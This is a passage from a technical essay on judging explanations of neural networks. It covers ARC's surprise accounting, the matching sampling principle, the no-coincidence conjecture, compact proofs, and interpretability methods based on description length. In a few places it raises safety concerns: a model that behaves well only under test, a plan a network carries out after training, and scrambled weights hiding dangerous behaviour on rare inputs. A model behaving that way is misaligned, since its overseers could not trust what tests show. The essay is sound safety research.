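ARC's next example has 32 parameters and takes three numbers as input. ARC shortened the explanation by using approximate symmetries in the weights, and believes it more or less fully understands this network, though it is less sure of this one. The example after that has 432 parameters and takes ten numbers, and ARC has not managed to explain it. ARC worked out roughly what 5 of its 16 neurons do. For example, two of them together track the largest number so far, and others compute the largest number with one position left out. Using this idea,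 ARC built a network by hand that is right 99% of the time, compared with 95.3% for the trained one.

The analysis doesn't lead to an adequate estimate of the trained network's accuracy, so by ARC's standard it isn't understanding, though many people would call it that. It shows one way to do the task, but ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in its own version.

### Length, information and work

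ARC describes the surprise of an explanation both as the number of times the explanation "just 'worked out' for no apparent reason" and as the number of its free parameters. Counting free parameters suggests measuring the explanation's description length, while counting coincidences suggests measuring information gain, which is how far the explanation moves us from the probabilities we started with.

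For Hilton's circuit, both measures give the same result. We need one yes-or-no digit to record that a gate in the top half differs from its counterpart. Before we notice this difference, the four combinations of AND and OR each have a probability of 1/4. Afterwards, the two that remain each have a probability of 1/2, so we have gained one bit of information.

The number of digits recorded and the information gain can also disagree. Once we have moved the NOT gates back to the inputs, the circuit can output TRUE every time even if its two halves aren't exact opposites. It is enough that each pair of gates contains at least one OR, because replacing an AND with an OR can only change outputs from FALSE to TRUE. A random pair meets this condition with probability 3/4, so the information gain is only 0.415 bits per pair, although recording each pair separately still takes a whole digit. The circuit's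 total information gain therefore falls from 16 bits to about 12.

In the 10-parameter network the difference goes the other way. "These two coefficients are almost equal" is one more yes-or-no statement, but ARC counted its information gain, which is 11 bits because two unrelated coefficients would agree that closely only about once in 2^11 times.

Because codes and probabilities correspond, we could make description length agree with information gain by writing explanations in a code that matches the starting probabilities. In such a code, improbable statements are long even if they are short in English. But then we have to agree on the starting probabilities.

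Another weakness of both measures is that the estimation method can contain information. Suppose we estimate the average output of a circuit with 100 wires, and the explanation states for each pair of wires whether to keep track of their correlation. There are 4,950 pairs, so a simple code takes 4,950 bits. If the method has one switch that turns on all the correlations, the same explanation takes 1 bit. We could also add a switch that replaces the estimate with the frequency observed over all inputs. For Hilton's circuit, that would give a total of 1 bit and explain even less than Laplace's rule.

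A third measure is the amount of computation needed to get from the explanation to the estimate. Keeping track of all 4,950 correlations takes the same work whether we request it with one switch or with thousands. This measure also counts work that the other two leave out. For example, describing the pattern of NOT gates took 15 bits, but using it also required carrying the correlations through three layers of the circuit.

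However, the surprise that remains in the behaviour is measured in bits, so adding computing steps to it again requires a rule for converting steps into bits, such as Levin's.

### Brute facts from the training data

Hilton's circuit and a network that compares numbers are purely mathematical objects, so everything they do has a mathematical reason, even if nobody has found it. This isn't true of a network that has learned from human writing. If we give the language model GPT-2 the word "Barack", it continues with "Obama". The reason lies in American political history, which we can't derive from the network's weights, so we have to treat the pairing as a brute fact about the training data.

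A single fact of this kind is easy to score. If the model chooses among 50,000 words, naming "Obama" in the explanation takes about 16 bits. After that, we save almost 16 bits each time the name comes up. The explanation contains a small lookup table, which is acceptable because no shorter explanation would work.

It is hard to decide which facts an explanation can leave unexplained. For example, "the model behaves well whenever people ask it to" may hold in every test. But if we accept that as a brute fact, the explanation leaves out whether the model would still behave well outside the tests, which is what ARC most wants to know.

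We can also explain too much. Suppose a network has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but nothing in it connects the two facts. An explanation that derived both from gravity might be shorter than one that listed them separately. It would explain the world better, but it would be a worse explanation of the network because the network does not work that way. Searching for such connections could also take far longer than training the network did, and might never reach the facts that matter for safety.

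One reply is that training already determines which facts the network stores separately. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the network's errors, with no instructions about which facts to memorise and which to derive from a general rule. The network memorises "Obama" because nothing else in the data predicts the name, and it uses a general rule where that works better. If we build the explanation alongside the network, with a score that mirrors training, then the facts the network stores separately should be the basic ones in the explanation.

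On this view, the fact that the network predicts "Obama" after "Barack" takes few bits to state because it corresponds to a small part of the weights. "Behaves well when asked" is short in English, but in a language that refers to the parts of the network, stating it could take about as many bits as describing the whole network. Deriving it from simpler facts would then take fewer bits in total.

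I find this reply convincing for facts that affect how well the network does in training.

 

The argument is weaker for a plan that the network would carry out only after training. Such a plan doesn't affect the errors that training reduces, so a score that mirrors training gives no obvious reason to use bits to describe the plan. Yet a safety researcher most needs the explanation to include this kind of structure.

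ARC now allows sampling to estimate facts about the world, but not facts about the model. For example, we can't work out from first principles how often people ask a chatbot for homework help or relationship advice, so we have to count. ARC accepts this because, unless someone has tampered with the data, nobody has optimised the world to mislead us. But training has optimised the weights to produce behaviour that looks good, so estimates of what the model does with its inputs must come from its structure.

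This means an explanation can assume fewer brute facts. For example, a chess network that learned by playing against itself may treat a queen as worth nine pawns. That value follows from the rules of chess and the way the players choose their moves, so an explanation has to derive it rather than just list it.

ARC has so far spent very little time on real data. In *Returning to ARC*, the executive director lists separating facts about the environment from the workings of the model among the group's most ambitious goals. He estimates about a 10% chance that the group will achieve those goals before AI systems make its work obsolete.

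## Proof length and computing cost as rival measures

ARC has completed surprise accounting only for very small networks, and the method does not count the computation needed to use an explanation. Two other scores measure that computation directly. One is the length of a proof that a network performs well, and the other is the computation needed to estimate its performance to a given accuracy.

### Proving that a network finds the largest number

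Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, to report the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average the networks are right on 99.92% of inputs, and they all work in much the same way. A mechanism called attention determines how much each item a transformer reads contributes to its output. In these networks, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, and the network copies the number with the most attention to its output.

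Each proof consists of a program that calculates a percentage from a network's weights and a general argument that this percentage never exceeds the network's true accuracy. The length of the proof is the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. Proofs range from a trivial one, which requires no computation and shows only that the accuracy is at least 0%, to a brute-force one, which runs the network on all 64^4 (about 16.8 million) inputs and gives the exact accuracy.

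The proofs in between use what the researchers know about the network. For example, they show that if the network is right on every input built from only three of the numbers (the largest, the last and one other), it is also right on the full input. The program then checks combinations of three numbers instead of four. Shorter proofs check combinations of two and assume the worst about the third. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and compared them on the 151 networks.

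| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2^47 | 99.9% | 2^30 |
| Check three numbers at a time | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^14 |
| Check two numbers at a time | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |
| The same, with a cruder bound on attention | 2^21 | 31.6% | 2^12 |

The last column counts the free parameters still needed to describe the network's behaviour if the structure the proof assumes is right. Brute force assumes no structure, so it needs a lookup table with 64 scores for each of the 16.8 million inputs, or about a billion numbers.

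Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs tend to leave fewer numbers unexplained. Part of this is automatic, because every unexplained number adds to a proof's length. Comparing proofs of equal length is more informative. Some proof strategies assume that attention depends only on the size of a number. This is nearly true of all the networks, and the closer it is to true for a network, the higher the bound the same proof gives. In one group of proofs, this closeness accounts for 41% of the variation in the bound. So at a fixed length, the bound partly measures how faithful an explanation is, although the proofs did not lead to any new insight into the networks.

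*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a way to grade any account of a network's mechanism for accuracy and simplicity, regardless of how people found the account. Slides from the Topos Institute (2024) list follow-up work that uses compact proofs to compare rival accounts of networks trained on group operations, which generalise addition. Other follow-up work shortens the treatment of multilayer perceptrons, a common type of layer that the networks above lack.

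However, each proof gets separate grades for length and tightness, and no rule determines how many operations a percentage point is worth. ARC compares these grades to the two parts of total surprise, but points out that only the parts of total surprise share a unit.

### Worst cases and best guesses

The bounds weaken quickly as proofs get shorter because a proof must cover the worst case. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. If we approximate the product by a simple pattern, the error is small. If we approximate each matrix separately, which takes less computation, we must assume that the four errors combine in the most harmful way. In the Topos Institute's example, the exact size of an error term is about 1.8. A bound based on part of the product is 5.7, and one built step by step from the separate matrices is 97.

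The errors mostly don't reinforce each other, but a proof must show this, and Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short reason why they don't. ARC concludes that provable guarantees are unrealistic for large networks and prefers to assume that errors are unrelated unless someone points out a connection.

Gabriel Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, did this for a transformer that finds the largest of ten different numbers. He described the distribution of each quantity inside the network by ten values, one for each tenth, and combined the quantities as if they were independent. He estimated that the network gives the right answer an average probability of 0.99992, and the measured value was 0.99990.

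This is much closer than the proofs came, but the comparison is loose. The table is for networks that read four numbers, the largest input for which brute force was feasible. Unlike a proved bound, an estimate can also be too high. When Wu added random noise to the network's weights, his estimates were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. He didn't calculate the total surprise of his explanation, but strongly suspected it was more than ARC's standard allows.

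### Competing with random samples

Since 2025, ARC has mostly judged explanations by how accurate the resulting estimates are and how much computation they take. It compares these estimates with random sampling, which runs the network on N random inputs and averages the results. The expected squared error of sampling is V/N, where V is the variance of a single run, so halving the typical error takes four times as many runs.

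The 432-parameter network that ARC has failed to explain shows how well sampling works. The network gives the right answer 95.3% of the time, so V is about 0.045. Ten thousand runs typically estimate its accuracy to within 0.2 percentage points and take fewer than 30 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second.

ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that a mechanistic estimate, one that doesn't generalise from cases, can always do as well. For every network architecture there should be an estimator, and for every setting of the weights an explanation at most proportional to them in length. For any tolerance ε, the estimator should achieve

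squared error ≤ ε² × V

in at most a constant multiple of the time that 1/ε² runs of the network take. To keep the explanation from just stating the answer, ARC averages both sides over random questions about the network.

The argument for the principle starts from a circuit with 100 input bits. A simple estimate is that it outputs 1 half the time, but about 10,000 samples would reveal that the true figure is 49%. The difference may arise because several gates share inputs, which an explanation can point out. Or it may be that only ten of the input bits matter, and by chance 49% of their 1,024 combinations give a 1. The explanation then only has to name the ten bits, because the estimator can check the combinations itself. If it has time to check only 512, it assumes that half of the rest give a 1, and its typical error is about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random samples.

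In this example, the chance details add to the computing time but not to the explanation. ARC now relies on this to avoid deciding in advance which details of a computation deserve an explanation. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, David Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, had described that decision as a crucial, unsolved problem. In a 2026 reply, ARC described a family of estimators that have different computing budgets but all use the same explanation. The explanation covers the network's structure, and estimators with larger budgets handle more of the unstructured detail.

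This score is easier to use than surprise accounting because anyone can measure it. We run the estimator, count the operations, and compare its estimate with one from a very long sampling run. We don't have to decide which steps of an explanation are coincidences or how many bits of optimisation went into training. The score also suits ARC's aim of estimating the risk of rare disasters. Suppose a disaster requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about 10^18 runs to see one such disaster, but if we know about the three events, we can estimate the probability of each from about a million runs and multiply the three estimates.

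The score has no criterion for when an explanation is complete, whereas surprise accounting bases one on the number of bits of optimisation behind the network. An estimate that matches 10,000 samples of the 432-parameter network could still miss any structure that changes its accuracy by less than 0.2 points. ARC generally considers matching sampling easier than full understanding.

### From random networks to trained ones

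The clearest success so far is with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates the average output of multilayer perceptrons with random weights. The method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and works out, layer by layer, the neurons' averages, the correlations between pairs of neurons and, if there is enough compute, relations among three or four neurons.

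For networks with 256 neurons per layer and two hidden layers, the best versions of the method had about a thousandth of the squared error of sampling with the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, their error was 10 to 100 times smaller than that of sampling, and with eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The method is especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,700 samples, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 to within 30%, while that many samples would usually not have included the event at all.

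Wu and colleagues also proved that for a fixed depth and a small enough error, the advantage over sampling grows in proportion to the network's width. The proof covers only polynomial activation functions, though the experiments used others. Random weights have no learned structure, so the method needs no explanation as input. The results are therefore good evidence that mechanistic estimates can beat sampling, but much weaker evidence that explanations of trained networks exist.

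The 432-parameter network is trained, has only 16 internal neurons, and applies the same weights ten times in a row. Wu and colleagues list trained networks and narrow ones as open problems, and ARC expects networks that reuse their weights to be much harder even when the weights are random. ARC roughly understands five of the neurons, which have few strong connections, but most of the other eleven have many, and the errors from approximating them accumulate.

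ARC has published the network and challenged others to find a mechanistic method that estimates its accuracy as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation. A single estimate could be right by luck, so ARC suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging the squared error over many noisy copies. ARC would consider a solution a major breakthrough. Neither Wu and colleagues nor ARC's 2026 overview of its research reports a solution.

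### A short reason for every coincidence

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) bases its belief that explanations exist on the no-coincidence principle. Its 2025 paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns the principle into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which never give the same output for two different inputs.

A circuit that turns 60 bits into 60 bits has about a trillion inputs that end in 20 zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random permutation, each of these inputs has about a one in a million chance of giving an output that also ends in 20 zeros, so we expect about a million such cases. Having no such case would be a coincidence of about 1.5 million bits, which means a probability of about 1 in 2^(1.5 million).

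A search for a lucky circuit can't explain this. A random circuit of this size, of the kind ARC suggests, has 400 layers, and specifying its gates and wiring takes at most about 231,000 bits. Even a search through all such circuits should find none that has this property by chance. Yet some do have it, such as a circuit that flips every bit and so turns final zeros into final ones.

The conjecture is that a fast program can check reasons why a circuit has this property. The program reads a circuit and a piece of advice. For every circuit with the property, some advice of moderate length makes the program accept, while for 99% of random circuits no advice does. ("Fast" and "moderate" mean that the running time and advice length grow no faster than a fixed power of the circuit's size.) The 99% figure is a convenience, and Hilton finds a stricter version plausible, in which the program can accept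 at most a fraction ε of random circuits but the running time and advice length grow exponentially in 1/ε.

The advice doesn't have to be a proof, because the program may wrongly accept some circuits. If it could never be wrong, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would imply that every circuit that never produces a certain output has a short proof of that fact. ARC and most complexity theorists think NP = coNP is false.

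An earlier version of the conjecture used circuits that always output 1. ARC dropped that version partly because a program could ignore the advice and try the circuit on a few random inputs, which detects the pattern without explaining it. In the new version, sampling doesn't help with large circuits because the cases that would rule out the property are too rare to find.

ARC's experiments support the conjecture for small circuits, because the ones with the property also have obvious structure. But in the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC acknowledges that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. One critic there points out that some provable statements have proofs astronomically longer than the statements themselves, and expects any system of heuristic arguments to have the same problem. The critic also argues that many facts about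 simple programs, such as the fact that a particular program never stops, have no shorter explanation than running the program.

ARC replies that many such facts aren't surprising enough to need a reason. If it takes 10 bits to pick out one program, and each program has a 1% chance of doing something odd, then about 10 of the 1,024 programs will do it. The conjecture concerns coincidences that are much larger, in bits, than the number of bits needed to pick out the case. In the example above, the coincidence is 1.5 million bits, and picking out the case takes 231,000.

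This answers the critic's examples but doesn't rule out large circuits that have the property for reasons no fixed program can recognise. ARC thinks the conjecture, if true, probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, so the evidence may remain indirect. Matolcsi calls the general principle dubious but at least somewhat plausible. ARC says it might stop believing that neural networks are explainable in its sense, and change its research direction, if the conjecture turned out to be false.

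### Scrambled circuits

Even if every coincidence has a short reason, the kind of scrambling that most cryptographers believe is possible could hide it.

Scrambling the circuit that flips every bit doesn't refute the conjecture, because a short reason still exists. The advice can contain the original circuit and the random choices made while scrambling it, and the checking program can repeat the scrambling and compare the results. But someone who has only the scrambled circuit can't efficiently find this advice. Similarly, scrambled weights could hide dangerous behaviour on some rare input.

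ARC plans to record structure during training, which leads to another version of the matching sampling principle. In this version, an explaining program observes every step of training and runs for at most a constant multiple of the training time. ARC would accept doubling the cost of training to avoid a catastrophe.

This would work only for people who can observe the training. Someone who downloads the finished model has the same weights but in the worst case has no way to find the explanation. Ordinary training may never produce weights that are this hard to analyse, but ARC wants methods that would work even on such weights.

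### Agreements that replace the code

Neither score requires measuring an explanation's length in a particular language, but both depend on other conventions. Gross and colleagues count only the calculations on a network's weights, not the general argument that holds for every network. That argument is like the code that sender and receiver agree on before the first message. Leaving it out is reasonable if it is short, but someone could hide a brute-force check of one particular network in a long one.

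The amount of computation an estimate takes depends on what we count. Wu and colleagues count arithmetic operations, although a small fraction of these takes up most of the running time in their software. They leave out repeated operations that better software could avoid, and assume the ordinary method of matrix multiplication throughout. These choices could reverse a narrow advantage over sampling, but probably not a thousandfold one. The matching sampling principle allows any constant factor, much as Kolmogorov complexity allows an additive constant for the choice of universal machine. The principle is therefore less sensitive to how we count, but it doesn't help us rank two explanations of the same network if they take similar amounts of computation.

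We also have to choose which networks and questions to average over, and this choice plays the same role as the reference class in surprise accounting. ARC says that retraining the network from different random starting points would be a better test than adding noise to its weights, but would take more compute. An estimator could do well on noisy copies but badly on retrained networks.

One of ARC's ideas for proving the principle relies on description length. ARC hopes that a network behaves like a random one if no much shorter program can quickly rebuild it. A method for random networks would then work on it without any explanation. If such a program does exist, it would serve as the explanation. ARC doesn't know whether one could find it in the time training takes.

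## Description length as a target for interpreting neural networks

ARC aims for complete explanations, but other researchers, who study language models, accept approximate descriptions and try to make them as short as possible. They work in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the algorithms that neural networks have learned.

### Features in place of neurons

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers called activations. This list has 768 numbers in the smallest version of GPT-2. A single number usually responds to several unrelated things, so we learn little by reading the list one number at a time.

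A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network whose encoder turns the list of 768 numbers into a much longer list of, say, 25,000 numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each place in the longer list is a feature, which researchers hope will stand for one concept. The decoder has a fixed pattern of 768 numbers for each feature, and the set of these patterns is called the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each active feature's pattern by the feature's strength and adds up the results to get roughly the original activations. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and sparsity, meaning few active features.

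A larger dictionary makes sparsity easier to achieve. Suppose one feature stands for French and another for cooking, so that a French recipe activates both. If we add a feature for French recipes, only one has to be active. We can keep adding narrower features until every data point has its own and only one is active at a time. This gives the best possible sparsity, but the dictionary is then a lookup table. Real autoencoders move in this direction as they grow, which researchers call feature splitting. In one language model, researchers found dozens of features for the letter P in different contexts.

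### Counting bits instead of features

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed to count the bits a sender needs to transmit the activations with the autoencoder's help. If k features out of D are active, and each strength takes B bits, the message for one token takes at most about

k × (B + log2 D) bits.

Identifying each active feature takes log2 D bits, a number that rises as the dictionary grows. One published autoencoder for GPT-2 has about 65 active features per token out of 25,000. With 7 bits for each feature's strength, describing a token's activations takes 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 activations directly, at 7 bits each, takes 5,376 bits. The comparison is slightly biased towards the autoencoder because it captures only 93% of the variation in the activations.

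Ayonrinde and colleagues imagine a lookup table with one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens. GPT-2 has 50,257 different tokens, so naming an entry takes about 1,999 bits. They give the total as 13,993 bits, but that figure is 1,999 multiplied by 7, whereas their formula adds 7. The formula gives 2,006 bits, so the lookup table still needs more bits than the autoencoder, but the difference is much smaller.

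A lookup table that holds only the training data would even win this comparison. If there are a billion data points, naming one takes 30 bits. The table is a bad description because its dictionary needs another 5,376 bits for every entry. Ayonrinde and colleagues include the decoder in their definition of description length but leave it out of these figures, because the sender transmits it only once. That is reasonable for a dictionary of fixed size, but a lookup table needs a new entry for each new data point. As with any two-part code, the score therefore works only if it includes both the dictionary and the bits used to name its entries.

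To find the best autoencoder, Ayonrinde and colleagues first set a limit on reconstruction error. They train many autoencoders that meet this limit, round the feature strengths as coarsely as it allows, and calculate the average message length from how often each feature takes each value. Then they keep the autoencoder with the shortest average message.

Researchers used description length to compare autoencoders trained on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Narrow autoencoders with many active features learned dots and small fragments. Very wide ones with few active features learned nearly complete digits, much like individual images from the collection. An autoencoder between these extremes gave the shortest description, and its features look like pen strokes that several digits share. The result is encouraging, but it relies on judging the features by eye, and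 images of digits are far simpler than the activations of a language model.

Description length also gives a rule for when to split features, which is to split them only if doing so shortens the code. Suppose French and cooking each occur in 10% of texts and are independent, so 1% of texts have both. Coding the two features separately takes 0.938 bits per text on average. Replacing them with three features that never occur together (only French, only cooking, and both) improves sparsity, because fewer features are active on average, but it lengthens the code to 0.954 bits. If each topic still occurred in 10% of texts but the two occurred together in 9%, the three features would take only 0.598 bits, so the split would be justified.

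Choosing features for sparsity can also give a different result from choosing them for short description length when concepts form a hierarchy. Every bird is an animal, so we could use one feature for animals and a second for birds, which is coded only when the first is active. Separate features for birds and for other animals are sparser, because only one is active at a time. The hierarchy always gives a shorter code, but the difference can be tiny. If 10% of texts mention an animal and half of those animals are birds, the hierarchy takes 0.569 bits per text and the separate features take 0.573.

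### Descriptions people can read in parts

A short description can still be unreadable, as a compressed computer file is. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a requirement called independent additivity, which says that the explanation of several features together must be roughly the sum of the explanations of each one. Without it, understanding one feature could require knowing which others are active, and 25,000 features form about 312 million pairs. A decoder that adds patterns meets the requirement, as does one that arranges features in trees like the one for animals and birds. A decoder that combines features in more complicated ways might allow shorter messages, but it fails the requirement.

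The requirement concerns how people understand the description, and it doesn't ensure that the network uses the features. *Evaluating Explanations*, which Ayonrinde wrote with Louis Jaburi, credits switching from sparsity to description length with solving several problems, including unwanted feature splitting and the choice of dictionary size. But it points out that some of an autoencoder's features may have little effect on the network's output. These features help describe the activations but don't explain what the network does with them.

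### Dividing the weights

A network's weights carry out the computation that produces its activations, so Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, split up the weights rather than the activations. They treat all the weights as one long list of numbers and look for a set of lists, called components, that add up to it. Each component should contain one mechanism. For example, the knowledge that the sky is blue might involve many neurons in several layers but still be a single component.

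Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, trains the components to meet three conditions:

- The components add up to the original weights.
- For any input, a few components are enough to reproduce the network's output. The method estimates from gradients how much each component affects the output, keeps the ones that matter most, and runs the network with only those.
- Each component is simple, which here means that its weight matrices have low rank. A matrix of rank one detects a single pattern in its input and writes a single pattern to its output, and the rank counts how many such pairs a matrix needs.

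The last two conditions stand in for description length. A neuron-by-neuron account of a network is perfectly accurate, but for each input it is longer than one that lists only the mechanisms in use. Braun and colleagues tested the method on three toy networks whose mechanisms they knew. One computed more functions than it had neurons, and another spread each function over several layers. The method recovered the known mechanisms in all three with a small error, but it needed a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings.

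### Removing parts to test them

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) extended the approach to a complete language model with a method called adversarial parameter decomposition. The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, called subcomponents, plus a small remainder. A second network estimates each subcomponent's importance for each token, from 0 to 1. An importance of 0 means that we should be able to remove the subcomponent, fully or partly, without changing the output. Training pushes the importances down while keeping the output close to the original after such removals, called ablations.

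If the test always removes all the unimportant parts together, components that have nothing to do with how the network works could pass it. We could invent a separate component for every text in the training data, choose its weights so that it gives the right output for that text, and mark it as unimportant for every other text. One last component could make them all add up to the original weights. Each text would then need only one component, and the network's output would be perfect.

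Bushnaq and colleagues exclude this lookup table by requiring that the network's output stay the same when any combination of the unimportant parts is removed. If some of the invented components stay switched on, they interfere with the one meant to produce the output. Under the same rule, two parts that cancel each other both count as important, because removing only one changes the output, even though removing both does not.

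There are too many combinations to try them all, so the method tests random ones and uses an optimiser to search for the most damaging ones. These worst-case ablations are the main improvement over an earlier method that used only random ones.

Rank is an imperfect measure of simplicity. In one theoretical example, a network contains 64 small circuits in groups of eight. The circuits in each group add up to a rank-one matrix, so limiting rank does not favour separating them. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore add a penalty that grows slightly faster than a subcomponent's frequency of use, so that two specialised subcomponents incur a smaller total penalty than one that does both jobs.

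Bushnaq and colleagues justify the penalty by the number of bits needed to write a subcomponent down. A rounding error does more total harm if the network uses the subcomponent more often, so the weights of frequently used subcomponents need more digits. If the harm grows with the square of the rounding error, the number of bits per weight grows as half the logarithm of the number of uses. The same rule sets the precision of a coin's bias in MDL. Still, they say they chose the exact formula mostly by trial and error.

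### Results on a language model

The model has four layers and 67 million parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed 24 of its matrices, which contain about 28 million of those parameters. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents, of which training used 9,972. On average, 205 of these matter for any one token.

The decomposition shortens the description of what happens at one token, because 205 subcomponents contain fewer than 0.8 million numbers. The whole decomposition is not clearly shorter than the network, since its 9,972 subcomponents contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, depending on which matrices they belong to.

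The next table shows how well the model predicts text after various changes. The right column gives the fraction of its training that the original model had completed when it predicted equally well.

| Weights used | Bits per token | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.91 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 3.92 | 82% |
| Unimportant subcomponents weakened at random | 4.10 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with an importance above 0 | 4.24 | 12% |

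An increase in loss of only a third of a bit per token undoes most of the training. As far as we can tell, other methods do no better. In the one comparable result that Bushnaq and colleagues found, replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with an autoencoder with 16 million features raised the loss to that of a model trained with 10% of the compute.

The worst-case ablations show larger gaps. After 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination, the optimiser makes the model's predictions differ from the originals by about 1.2 bits per token. After 160 steps the difference is 36 bits, far worse than treating all 50,277 tokens as equally likely. So the model cannot do without some sets of supposedly unimportant subcomponents.

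Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness is too strict a requirement. A network can contain many circuits that are idle for a given input but add small random errors, which mostly cancel. An optimiser can selectively remove the errors that point one way so that the rest add up, but we would still want to call those circuits idle. Bushnaq and colleagues have no satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough, and they expect that a better decomposition could be much more robust than theirs.

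The evidence on feature splitting is stronger. They repeated the decomposition with between half and four times as many subcomponents available, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, not counting those active less than once in a million tokens. They ran the same test on transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but imitate what a layer does to its input. The number of features in use grew almost in proportion to the number available.

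Many subcomponents have recognisable roles. One responds to "it" and "there" where a form of "to be" is likely to follow. Two others work together to direct the model's attention to the previous few tokens. They do this across several attention heads, so analysing one head at a time would have missed part of the mechanism.

A correct description should also let us change the model in a predictable way. Bushnaq and colleagues picked a subcomponent that is active at the start of emoticons and rewrote its output so that the model would complete them as surprised faces. The edit worked, with some side effects on other text. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects. With only 10 examples, fine-tuning had fewer side effects near the emoticons but more elsewhere. They admit that they chose a favourable case. The experiment is modest evidence that the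 subcomponent does what they thought.

### Short weights and short computations

Bushnaq and colleagues want a short description of the computation, including what happens when several subcomponents feed into the same nonlinear neuron. Their method instead minimises a score that measures only the weights the computation uses, which they acknowledge is "merely a proxy measure". The score leaves out the interactions between matrices, which can be complicated even when the matrices are few and simple.

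They also draw graphs of how strongly each subcomponent influences later ones, but nobody can calculate the model's output from such a graph because it doesn't give the functions that connect the subcomponents. They know of no general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is, and consider finding one an open problem.

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for such questions. It uses category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how things combine. We can picture the network as a wiring diagram in which boxes are parts of the network and wires carry information between them. Many diagrams can describe the same behaviour, and the aim is to find one that makes the behaviour easy to explain.

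The length of an explanation then has two parts. Representation complexity is the number of bits needed to write down the diagram and the contents of each box. Interpretation complexity is the number of bits needed to translate those contents into human concepts. Gauderis and colleagues prove that the shortest form of the explanation is no longer than the two parts combined.

Gauderis and colleagues treat faithfulness as a constraint rather than a term in this sum. In ordinary MDL, a hypothesis may leave some of the data unexplained if that makes the total shorter. Here we know the network exactly, so they let the user limit how far the explanation may depart from it, and then look for the shortest explanation within that limit. This avoids trading errors against length, but the user has to choose the limit.

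The example is a network that classifies an input of 64 numbers as one of two animals in one of two colours. The description length counts 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each box or wire.

| Diagram | Bits for wiring | Bits for weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single box | 48 | 2,048 | 2,096 |
| The colour part also reads the animal part's intermediate result | 160 | 1,664 | 1,824 |
| Separate parts for animal and colour | 144 | 1,600 | 1,744 |

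The last diagram is the shortest and seems the easiest to understand. A shorter diagram isn't always easier to understand, so under the framework's parsimony criterion, a new diagram improves the explanation only if it saves at least as many bits of representation as it adds in interpretation.

Compressing the example further shows why this matters. The network is linear, so once the parts are separate, we can multiply the animal part's two matrices into one with 64 weights instead of 136, saving 576 bits. But if the four numbers between the two matrices stood for something useful, such as whether the animal has feathers, the shorter diagram would hide it. Whether to merge the matrices depends on how many bits of interpretation merging them would add, and Gauderis and colleagues give no way to measure this. In their example, they simply state that separating animal from colour doesn't make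 interpretation harder.

Gauderis and colleagues do show that compression always meets the criterion if the code assigns shorter lengths to diagrams that are easier to interpret. This is true almost by definition, and we still have to find such a code. Researchers often assume that sparse or low-rank descriptions are easier for people to understand because networks and people exploit the same regularities. Gauderis and colleagues treat that as a conjecture and suggest that sceptics can build it into the code as a luckiness function, so that being wrong only makes the description longer.

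### Simplicity among other virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think simplicity should be one of several standards for judging explanations. They start from a case in which two research groups studied networks trained on the same task and gave contradictory explanations that both looked valid. To help people choose between such explanations, *Evaluating Explanations* collects virtues from four philosophical accounts of explanation. Besides simplicity, these include accuracy, making predictions that observation could refute, fitting new data, connecting many facts, and appealing to general laws.

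We can measure an explanation's simplicity by the number of things it mentions, its description length, or the length of the shortest program that generates it. These measures can rank explanations differently, as sparsity and description length do for autoencoders. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard the right measure for neural networks as an open question.

Some of the other virtues are closer to description length than the list suggests. One comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that we cannot adjust its details to fit whatever happens. Ayonrinde and Jaburi express this as a local maximum of

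log(accuracy) − complexity,

where accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the data. If we measure complexity in bits, this is the length of the two-part message with a minus sign. A hard-to-vary explanation is therefore one that no small change can shorten in total. Connecting many facts also saves bits, because the facts share one description.

Other virtues of an explanation are separate from its length. One is fitting data that nobody had seen when the explanation was proposed, though short explanations often do this. Another is referring to real causes inside the network, which has nothing to do with length, as the eight-bit code for Hilton's circuit showed.

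Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate four methods against the list of virtues. Sparse autoencoders do well on accuracy but poorly on connecting facts and on general laws. Compact proofs do best overall. The ratings help find gaps, but the virtues can conflict and, like those on Kuhn's list, have no fixed weights.

### How short a faithful explanation can be

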